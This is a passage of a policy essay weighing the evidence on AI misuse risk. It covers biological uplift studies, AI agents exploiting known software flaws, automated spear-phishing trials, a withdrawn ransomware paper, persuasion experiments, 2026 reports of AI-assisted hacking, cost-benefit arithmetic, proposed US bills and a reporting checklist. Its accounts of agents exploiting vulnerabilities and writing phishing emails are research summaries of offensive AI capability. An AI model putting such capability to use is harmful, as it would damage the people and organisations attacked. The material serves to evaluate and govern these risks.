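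SB 53 didn't need strong evidence about weapons, because it mainly requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. In the text of the law, the California Legislature accurately credits the working group with "sound principles for policy" rather than a finding about risk.

### In defence of the report writers

Report writers can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they can't choose the evidence they get. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, key evidence about attackers and about AI safety tests is confidential, and the most informative tests are often prohibited. The UK government could have said almost nothing about AI and biological weapons in October 2023 if it had accepted only published studies with control groups. If Bommasani and colleagues had excluded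 company documents, they would have left out evidence from the people with the best access to the models.

Bommasani and colleagues also argued that policy shouldn't depend only on harms that have already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. That is true, but physicists can calculate what a bomb will do. Measurements are much more useful than reasoning for predicting how a beginner with a chatbot will do in a laboratory, because there is no comparable theory and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the Active Site trial.

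Report writers can also say, largely correctly, that their full texts are more careful than the sentences people quote. The UK paper stated that studies had no controls, and the California report described the evidence as inconclusive. Careful reports can also be useful to people who disagree. Many commenters on California's draft saw both benefits and dangers in open-weight models and recommended starting from a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which Lofgren had cited against SB 1047.

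Report writers decide where to put the caveats, and they know that most people will read only a sentence or two. In the California report, "inconclusive" and "has grown" are on different pages, so Wiener's office could quote one without the other. Bengio and colleagues put "larger studies are needed" in the same sentence as their finding, so anyone who wants to leave it out has to quote only part of the sentence.

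## Cyberattacks, fraud and persuasion: small studies beside real-world records

Official reports on biological weapons rely on studies because there are almost no attacks to count. Criminals attack computers every day, so people can eventually check claims about AI and hacking against *field evidence*, which is records of what happens outside experiments, such as breach reports, complaints to police and security companies' case files.

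Field evidence also has weaknesses. Suppose a town's repair shops report twice as many working radios in autumn as in spring. Chatbots may be the reason, but if the shops didn't record who used one, nobody can attribute the extra repairs to AI. The shops may also have started filing reports more diligently, which is a form of *reporting bias*. There is also no baseline, such as a similar town without chatbots.

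### Fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own, on 15 software flaws that were public but that some system owners might not have fixed yet. In an isolated environment, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws, or 87 percent, while agents running on nine other models exploited none.

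Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. The success rate for a single attempt was 40 percent. Counting the best of five is reasonable because an attempt cost only $3.52 on average and an attacker may need to succeed only once. But the agent had the public description of each flaw. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7 percent, a figure given in the paper's abstract. The study was therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could use flaws other people had found, but weak evidence that it could break into systems unaided.

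The sample of 15 flaws is also small. The 95 percent confidence interval around 13 out of 15 runs from about 60 to 98 percent, and even that assumes a random sample, whereas the team could include only flaws it managed to reproduce. The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure human uplift either. The team's estimate that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper than an expert assumes the expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour.

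*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87 percent figure without the sample size, the five attempts or the 7 percent. It also states that "commercial vulnerability scanners" scored zero. Fang and colleagues had used two open-source scanners. These can't exploit flaws on their own, and the team couldn't run them on several of the 15 flaws.

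### A hundred and one inboxes

A White House memorandum in October 2024 called for better tests of whether AI can carry out phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reported one that December. They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and learned the truth afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked:

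| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic scam message | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the AI emails performed 350 percent better than the control group. The arithmetic is correct, but the control was a generic scam message, so the comparison mostly shows that a personal, relevant email works better than a generic one. The comparison with human experts is closer to a measure of uplift, and it found no difference. But the groups were so small that the 95 percent interval extends about 27 percentage points either way. Describing the AI emails as "on par with human experts" therefore treats a failure to detect a difference as a finding of equality.

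(The paper puts 25 people in the fully automated group, but no whole number of people out of 25 makes 54 percent. The sizes of the two AI groups may have been swapped, since 14 out of 26 is 54 percent and 14 out of 25 is 56 percent. If so, the same number of people clicked in both.)

The claim about cost is better supported. Researching a target and writing a personal email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the AI system did the same for about four cents. The team timed itself on only four targets, but the gap is so large that a more precise estimate would hardly change it.

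Clicking a link is also different from being defrauded. Participants clicked on what looked like an invitation to join a research project, and nobody lost money or a password. They had told the researchers their university and field when they signed up for the study, which made it easier for the AI to find information about them.

Heiding and colleagues also cited an increase in phishing complaints to the FBI, from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They called this "over 200%" more, but it is about 160 percent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of that period passed before criminals could use it. The complaints show that phishing was a growing problem, but they don't show that AI caused the growth.

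### How to get 80 percent

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, used field evidence on 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. In such attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two MIT researchers and two employees of the company Safe Security wrote the paper, which had the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

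The figure comes from a table of eight criminal groups that the paper calls AI-enabled. Their attacks add up to 2,272, which is 80.83 percent of 2,811 and the same number the paper links to AI. Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by these groups, whether or not it involved AI. Their method would therefore have produced 80.83 percent even if AI had played no part in any of them. If AI had played a part in one in twenty of the groups' attacks, the true share would have been about 4 percent.

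Even the label "AI-enabled" had weak support in places. For a group with 314 attacks, the cited source is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". This is a prediction about the year after the data end.

The paper makes a stronger claim in its executive summary than in its main text. In the main text, 80.83 percent of attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but according to the executive summary, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In the trade-press article *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) then wrote that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

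TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's own evidence that companies responding to attacks kept finding the same old ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is a strong reason to doubt that AI had transformed ransomware. But those records can't establish his further claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because an investigator who can see that someone used a stolen password often can't tell whether a chatbot helped to steal it.

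Field evidence made the error easier to correct. Ransomware investigators could compare the claim with their own cases, and MIT withdrew the paper the year it came out. No one could check the MIT classroom exercise on pandemic viruses against real cases, and legislative staff were still citing it two years later.

### Tens of thousands of conversations

Studies of political persuasion now use large samples. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters whose chatbot argued for Kamala Harris moved about four points toward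 her on a 100-point scale.

The phishing trial had too few participants to measure an effect that small. With a thousand people in each group, its confidence interval would have been about four points either way instead of 27. Large samples also let researchers compare the causes of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and instructing models to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring messages to the individual did. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

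It is uncertain whether the effects last outside the experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. That is a substantial share for one conversation, but these people had been paid to have it. In ordinary life they might close the window, or hear the opposite argument the next day. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the effect on paid participants, but it wouldn't show whether the effect lasts in ordinary life. Election results would be poor field evidence, because a change of a few points in opinion could have many causes.

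### The autumn of 2026

In a forecast for the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. If the forecast is right, cyber records should eventually show that increase.

On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that there was no sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, though experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, three NCSC officials wrote that they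 had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

People who said in late September that there was no evidence of a rise were describing the public record correctly, but the rise was just beginning. Real-world evidence arrives late because victims have to notice an attack, report it and work out what happened, and then someone has to add up the reports.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports a "marked rise" but gives no number of incidents, so readers can't tell how large it was. The attribution to AI is more convincing than in the ransomware paper, because the officials described particular tools and the traces they leave. They called the tools' activity noisy, which makes it easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be quieter.

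The NCSC post is also easy to quote selectively in support of either side. As Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the officials wrote that the tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible because the attackers were using known weaknesses, but finding and exploiting them faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

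Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September, so the daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in the first 16 days of October.

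There were not necessarily five times as many attacks, because companies file the reports and one attack can affect many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack on a service provider on November 13 that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator had received from April to mid-October. As with the teams in RAND's exercise, the result depends on what counts as one unit. The same article gives some independent evidence of a real increase, since a private research firm also recorded a rise in breaches at such providers, from fewer than ten a month before the autumn to 52 in November.

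AI's role in the attacks is much less certain. *Double Trouble* first describes the attacks as "many powered by AI tools", but later says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI. The regulator's count of breaches can't show which description is right. Japan's government still promised emergency countermeasures, which was reasonable because companies need to protect personal data whoever or whatever attacks them. A proposal to restrict AI models because of these numbers would need better evidence of what the attackers used.

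News coverage of a Reuters survey shows how a range can be reduced to its highest value. In the survey, 16 security companies reported increases in breaches of 30 to 100 percent. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) opens with security firms saying that breaches "have doubled" and gives the range only later. The companies sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise them, but some also said they were turning customers away, which they seem unlikely to have invented as advertising.

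### Which early claims held up

Fang and colleagues' main claim, that an AI agent could exploit known flaws by itself and cheaply, has held up well. Two and a half years later, the NCSC described much the same pattern in real attacks. Johnson also reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker gave an agent basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

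That case also shows how out of date the study's reassuring finding is. In 2024, GPT-4 rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on December 1, 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw. Citing the 7 percent today as evidence of what AI can't do would badly understate its abilities.

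The records from late 2026 are less useful for judging the phishing trial because they mostly concern break-ins through software flaws, not deceptive emails. The trial's claim that AI makes personalised phishing much cheaper is plausible, but the NCSC's "marked rise" doesn't confirm it.

The new attacks also don't validate the ransomware paper, because its claim was about 2023 and 2024. Even if investigators found that AI had played a part in 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2026, a legislator who cited the paper in 2025 would still have relied on a number that contained no information about how often criminals used AI. Anyone who cited the study of software flaws in 2024 should still have included the 7 percent.

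### Too few attacks to count

Biologists can't expect a similar check. Suppose biological attacks happened once every two years on average, and AI doubled the rate to once a year. Someone counting attacks would need about 20 years to detect the change, using a one-sided test with the usual 5 percent threshold and 80 percent power. Japan had just under 200 reports a month last spring. At that rate, the same test could detect a doubling in about two days if the reports were independent. They aren't, so detection would take longer, but even a much longer count would take only weeks.

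After 20 years, the AI models that caused the doubling would be obsolete. The delay also matters more in biology because the harm can be much greater and harder to undo. After a cyberattack, a company can restore its files from a backup and fix the flaw that let the attacker in, and other companies can learn from its mistake. A single successful release of a pandemic virus could kill millions before investigators worked out whether AI had helped the attacker.

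## How much evidence should be required before acting

Policymakers can't wait for a record of biological attacks, so they have to decide with the studies they have. Two people can read the same trial correctly and still want different laws, because no trial can determine how much a society should give up to reduce a risk.

Suppose a town council worries that beginners who use chatbots to repair radios will wire them badly and start fires. It could ask repair shops to report burned radios, or it could ban chatbots from giving repair advice. Most people would demand more evidence for the ban than for the reporting request.

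### The precautionary argument

The argument for acting early has four premises: the harm could be vast and irreversible, the evidence is uncertain, waiting may do damage, and the proposed measure imposes a small enough burden. Anyone who accepts all four should want lawmakers to act now.

The size of the harm is the easiest premise to defend. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a GovAI report, assumes that an engineered virus that started an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. Nobody could undo its release. But people can imagine a disaster resulting from almost any technology, and from many of the rules meant to prevent one. If a restriction on AI slowed vaccine research before a natural pandemic, a great many people could die as a result. Deciding whether to act therefore also requires estimating how likely each disaster is.

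*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence on AI risks is biased as well as scarce. Companies choose which failures to disclose, researchers study what they can measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The paper cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time, so the successes were weak evidence of safety. Research can also be biased toward alarm. The abstract of the paper on the MIT classroom exercise, for example, claimed far more than the exercise could show.

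Some good evidence supports the premise that waiting is risky. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. On the other hand, waiting can provide more information, if someone is collecting it. A legislature that acted in June 2023, when the MIT paper came out, would have known almost nothing about whether novices could do the laboratory work.

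People who make the precautionary argument often assume that acting has few downsides, but Casper and colleagues give a reason for thinking so. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues say the worst outcome of requiring developers to register large models is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

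That seems fair for a register, but the paper proposes 15 such goals, and some would impose more than paperwork. One would require independent risk assessments, and another would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which could decide a lawsuit.

### The evidence-first argument

In September 2024, days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics published a short statement of the opposite view. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. (Bommasani was later the first author of the California report, with a mostly different team.)

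People who argue this way usually add that rules are costly and rarely reversed, but governments do reverse some of them. President Trump overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was signed. Statutes are harder to repeal, but legislators can include an expiry date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a recent federal draft would have blocked certain state AI laws for only three years. Waiting to regulate can also have irreversible results, because nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model.

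Some people argue that speculative risks crowd out proven ones, as Lofgren did in her letters about SB 1047. But people disagree about what has been proven. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, who opposed action on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. Lofgren considered discrimination a demonstrable harm. Someone who sets the standard of evidence high enough can dismiss either kind of risk.

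The third reason, that low standards reward weak research, is probably the strongest. If a one-hour exercise impresses lawmakers as much as a controlled trial does, researchers have less reason to pay for a control group. But a high standard can also reward companies for not running trials, because they then have no bad results to explain. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns businesses about putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court.

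Casper and colleagues are suspicious of the motives behind some of these arguments. They invite readers to guess the sources of three passages, one from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, one from testimony about tobacco in 1965 and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The passages do sound alike. But the resemblance doesn't show that the SB 1047 passage was wrong, since "we need more research" can be a stalling tactic in one debate and a plain description of another. They also found that five of the seventeen academics had industry ties that the statement didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies. Readers should have been told, although the ties don't refute the argument. (Transformer had noticed during the same debate that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" were sceptical of catastrophic risk to begin with.)

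The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and both imply that heavier measures need more evidence. Bommasani and colleagues support research on risk, transparency requirements, early-warning tests and the reporting of real-world harm. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but insist that it is also a reason to hurry with process regulation, because that produces the missing evidence.

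The two groups differ more over what should happen next. Bommasani and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability, with policy responses. People could then agree on how to respond to a development even if they disagree about whether it will happen. One milestone toward the blueprint is research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and suggest that existing work may already meet them. One of their examples for marginal risk is Sandbrink's 2023 article, which reported no experiment, so the milestone is too easy if that article helps to meet it.

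### When a measure pays for itself

Economists would compare the expected benefit of a measure with its cost. A measure is worth taking when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm in a given year, *L* is the loss if it happens, *s* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's annual cost.

Say there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a badly repaired radio starts a fire that costs the town $10 million. A warning label that prevents half of the expected loss is worth 0.001 × $10 million × 0.5, or $5,000 a year. If the label costs $1,000, the council should require it. A ban on chatbot repair advice might prevent the whole loss, which would make it worth $10,000 a year. If the ban costs $50,000, it makes sense only if the chance of a fire is at least 0.5 percent, five times the council's estimate. This minimum chance is the *break-even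 probability*, *C* / (*L* × *s*), where *C* is the cost of the measure, *L* is the loss from a fire, and *s* is the share of the expected loss that the measure prevents.

For biological attacks, *p* is very hard to estimate. Righetti tried to estimate it for one scenario, in which an individual or a tiny group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six numbers for each of three groups of people. For example, it starts with about 20 million people who have science or engineering degrees. It assumes that 1 percent of them could make the virus in a laboratory and that a third of those could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, which leaves 66,000 people. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there is about one capable attempt every 500 years. In the model, one in five of these attempts starts an epidemic, which kills 2.5 million people on average.

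Righetti then supposes that a trial finds AI raises the share of these graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 percent, and that AI can also help them write attack plans that experts consider satisfactory. The expected number of capable attempts by this group would rise 22-fold. A factor of 11 comes from greater ability, and the other factor of two comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they expected to succeed, an effect that no uplift trial can measure.

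For all three groups together, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. Righetti puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life. The 1.05 percent figure is highly uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to almost 13 percent.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, and Righetti reports that their medians were similar. That is true of the totals, but less true of the change due to AI. The subject experts' median went from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, which suggests an increase of about 2,000 rather than 12,000, though subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers toward his.

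The figure of 12,000 may be too low for a different reason. It is the difference between two medians, but a break-even calculation needs averages. A few simulated epidemics with huge death tolls pull the average up. Multiplying the increase of 0.9 percentage points by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 deaths a year.

### Three measures, three standards of evidence

At $8.75 million per life, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is a loss of about $22 trillion. The table applies that loss to three possible measures. The costs and the shares prevented are invented for illustration. A *hosted* model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter what people ask it.

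| Measure | Annual cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report test results | $20 million | 1% | 0.009% |
| Stronger safeguards on hosted models | $1 billion | 25% | 0.018% |
| Ban on releasing open weights | $50 billion | 50% | 0.46% |

The ban costs 2,500 times as much as the reporting duty and prevents 50 times as much of the loss, so the loss must be 50 times as probable to justify the ban as to justify the reporting duty.

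Studies matter here because they change *p*. Take the earlier example of a policymaker who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model gives substantial uplift. Suppose that "substantial" means enough to add Righetti's 0.9 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, and that otherwise the model adds nothing. Before any study, the added probability is 10 percent of 0.9 points, or 0.09 percent. The earlier calculations for strong and weak studies then give these results:

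| Evidence | Belief in substantial uplift | Added annual probability | Measures that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null result, 90 percent power | 1.2% | 0.010% | Reporting |
| Null result, 30 percent power | 7.6% | 0.068% | Reporting, safeguards |
| No study | 10% | 0.09% | Reporting, safeguards |
| Positive result, 30 percent power | 40% | 0.36% | Reporting, safeguards |
| Positive result, 90 percent power | 67% | 0.60% | All three |

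On these numbers, the reporting duty is worthwhile whatever the studies find. The safeguards are worthwhile unless a strong study finds no uplift, so a company can reasonably adopt them when its tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The ban is worthwhile only after a strong study finds uplift. The result of a small trial doesn't change any of the three decisions.

Different assumptions would change the table, especially for the ban. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If substantial uplift adds only 0.4 points, the hypothetical ban fails even when uplift is certain. It also fails if it prevents only 20 percent of the loss, which could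 easily happen if people keep using models that are already public or developers in other countries release new ones.

The calculation also treats every year separately, which understates the case for a ban. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model after release, but an open-weight model stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. One compromise is to delay a release for a few months while researchers test the model. A delay has much smaller downsides than a permanent ban and needs less evidence to justify.

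The real trial from 2025 doesn't rule out Righetti's scenario. Its confidence interval extends to a gain of slightly more than 10 percentage points, the size of the gain in that scenario. The comparison is loose because the trial's tasks were different and in some ways easier, but ruling out the scenario would require a larger trial with current models.

A critic could object that these probabilities are too uncertain to use. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote of the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The data on bioterrorism are somewhat better. Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would try and whether their virus would spread. Even without naming a probability, anyone who rejects a measure as too expensive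 has implicitly assumed that *p* is below its break-even point. The calculation at least lets people see which number they disagree about.

### DNA screening and transparency laws

Some measures make sense whether or not the uplift studies turn out to be right. The clearest is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025, which would require companies selling synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are. *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (Rocco), a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the group's president as saying there are currently "virtually no binding federal standards."

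Screening would stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot. Righetti's baseline risk, without the new AI abilities, is 0.15 percent a year. At $22 trillion per epidemic, that is an expected loss of about $33 billion a year. Screening that prevented 5 percent of that loss would be worth about $1.6 billion a year, or about $11.5 billion if AI raised the risk to 1.05 percent. A sceptic and a worried reader could both vote for the law while disagreeing about how valuable it is. The main uncertainty is how well screening works, particularly if AI also helps attackers get past it.

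In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert thought that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but would fall back to 0.4 percent with safeguards. That removes about 90 percent of the increase. The key findings describe the safeguards as mandatory DNA screening and protection against people who try to get round a model's refusals, but further down, the post says that the scenario also required the most advanced models to be closed. Citing the 90 percent for screening alone, or for a package that leaves open-weight models legal, is therefore overclaiming.

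Transparency laws are the next easiest case. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires. People who think AI gives little uplift should want companies to publish their tests because the results could show that heavier rules are unnecessary, while people who fear it gives a lot should want the results as a warning. But publication alone doesn't stop an attack, so its value depends on somebody reading the results and acting on them.

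Public money for better trials also makes sense on either reading. If an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, the forecasters' rise of 0.4 percentage points in annual risk adds $4 billion a year to the expected loss. A trial that could detect a difference that large is worth many millions of dollars, provided the result would change what someone does.

### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

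Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July relied on audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those are mostly process rules, and the argument for them is much the same as the argument for transparency laws.

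The power to block a model imposes little burden until someone uses it, so Congress could reasonably create the power on modest evidence and require strong evidence for each use. The regulator would then have the hard task of deciding what to do about a result as inconclusive as the one for Opus 4. Blocking an open-weight release would need the strongest evidence, because the developer has no hosted version with filters to offer instead.

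Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough. If the regulator accepted "no significant uplift" as proof, developers would have a reason to run small trials, because small trials rarely find a significant effect. A licensing system could therefore reward weak research, as low standards for alarming claims do.

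An approval step also needs enough qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different proposal with a similar step, and points out that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep up with new models. It adds that, with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations for testing.

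The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Placing evaluators there makes sense on either reading of the uplift studies, since they could find that a model is safer than its developer's cautious label suggests. The bill would also require models to meet government safety standards. That requirement is more burdensome and needs evidence that the standards correspond to real danger.

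The proposal's most ambitious provisions have little to do with uplift studies. The regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, a power aimed largely at AI that improves itself. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, a rule aimed largely at what models do on their own. A trial of novices in a laboratory is poor evidence for or against either provision, and anyone who cites such a trial should explain the connection.

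Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The delay is long given how quickly AI is improving, but if Congress paid for a larger version of the eight-week Active Site trial now, it could have the results before most of the rules applied.

### An accurate citation and a sufficient one

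Debates about these measures often merge the question of whether someone has described a study accurately with the question of whether the study is enough to justify the policy. The policy's drawbacks matter only to the second question, which also depends on the possible loss and the other evidence.

Senator Budd's press release misdescribed the MIT exercise, but the bill only asked for a strategy. A critic who pointed out the mistake would be right about the study but would not have given a reason to vote against the bill. Supporters sometimes excuse a false description because they think the policy is wise. Rocco begins by mentioning "growing concerns" that AI lowers the barrier to designing and acquiring dangerous sequences, and ends by referring to analyses of how AI "is lowering the barriers". DNA screening is a good idea even if AI is not lowering the barriers, so its supporters gain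 little by stating that claim as fact.

An accurate citation can also be too little evidence to act on. A lobbyist could correctly quote the success rates from the Active Site trial, with the confidence interval, and they still wouldn't justify removing the safeguards from a model released in late 2026.

Casper and colleagues end with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret the company's campaign of delay. Green wrote that scientific proof had never been the proper basis for political action, which should depend on what is "reasonable in the circumstance". That is a sensible standard for how much evidence to require. Lawmakers may decide to act on a weak study, but they should be able to say that it is weak.

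## Standards for running and reporting the studies

Lawmakers can say how weak a study is only if the researchers have published enough detail for them to judge it. Since 2025, researchers have proposed standards for running and reporting AI misuse studies. Some recommendations mainly prevent overclaiming, others mainly prevent underclaiming, and a few reduce one error but increase the other.

### A checklist for company reports

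*STREAM (ChemBio)*, released in August 2025, is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models. Its developers, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts. The first version is limited to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria cover how each test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, how the company tried to get the model's best performance, what the results were, what human or other baseline they were compared with, and how the company interpreted them.

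A grader gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for each that it partly satisfies. For example, a report earns half a point for a labelled confidence interval and the full point if it also states how many times the company ran the test. The information has to be in the report itself. A company that leaves out the experts' scores on a benchmark gets no credit for them even if they appear in the benchmark's original paper, because few readers of a system card will look them up there.

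The most demanding criteria concern interpretation. A company should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those cut-offs before running the test. It should also state what results would have changed its conclusion, how much time its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

*STREAM* includes a sample answer in which an imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would call for more tests, because failing an easy quiz is more informative than passing one. Readers can then see that citing a high score as proof of danger would be overclaiming, and they would notice if the company later changed the cut-off.

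### What the first audit found

Two months later, three of the checklist's developers applied it to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available. All three predate the checklist, so the companies couldn't have been following it.

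The audit counted 23 of the 28 criteria because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and tests graded by software. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. The unmet criteria included giving an example question and stating concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reporting also varied between tests in the same document. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report did not meet more than five for any test.

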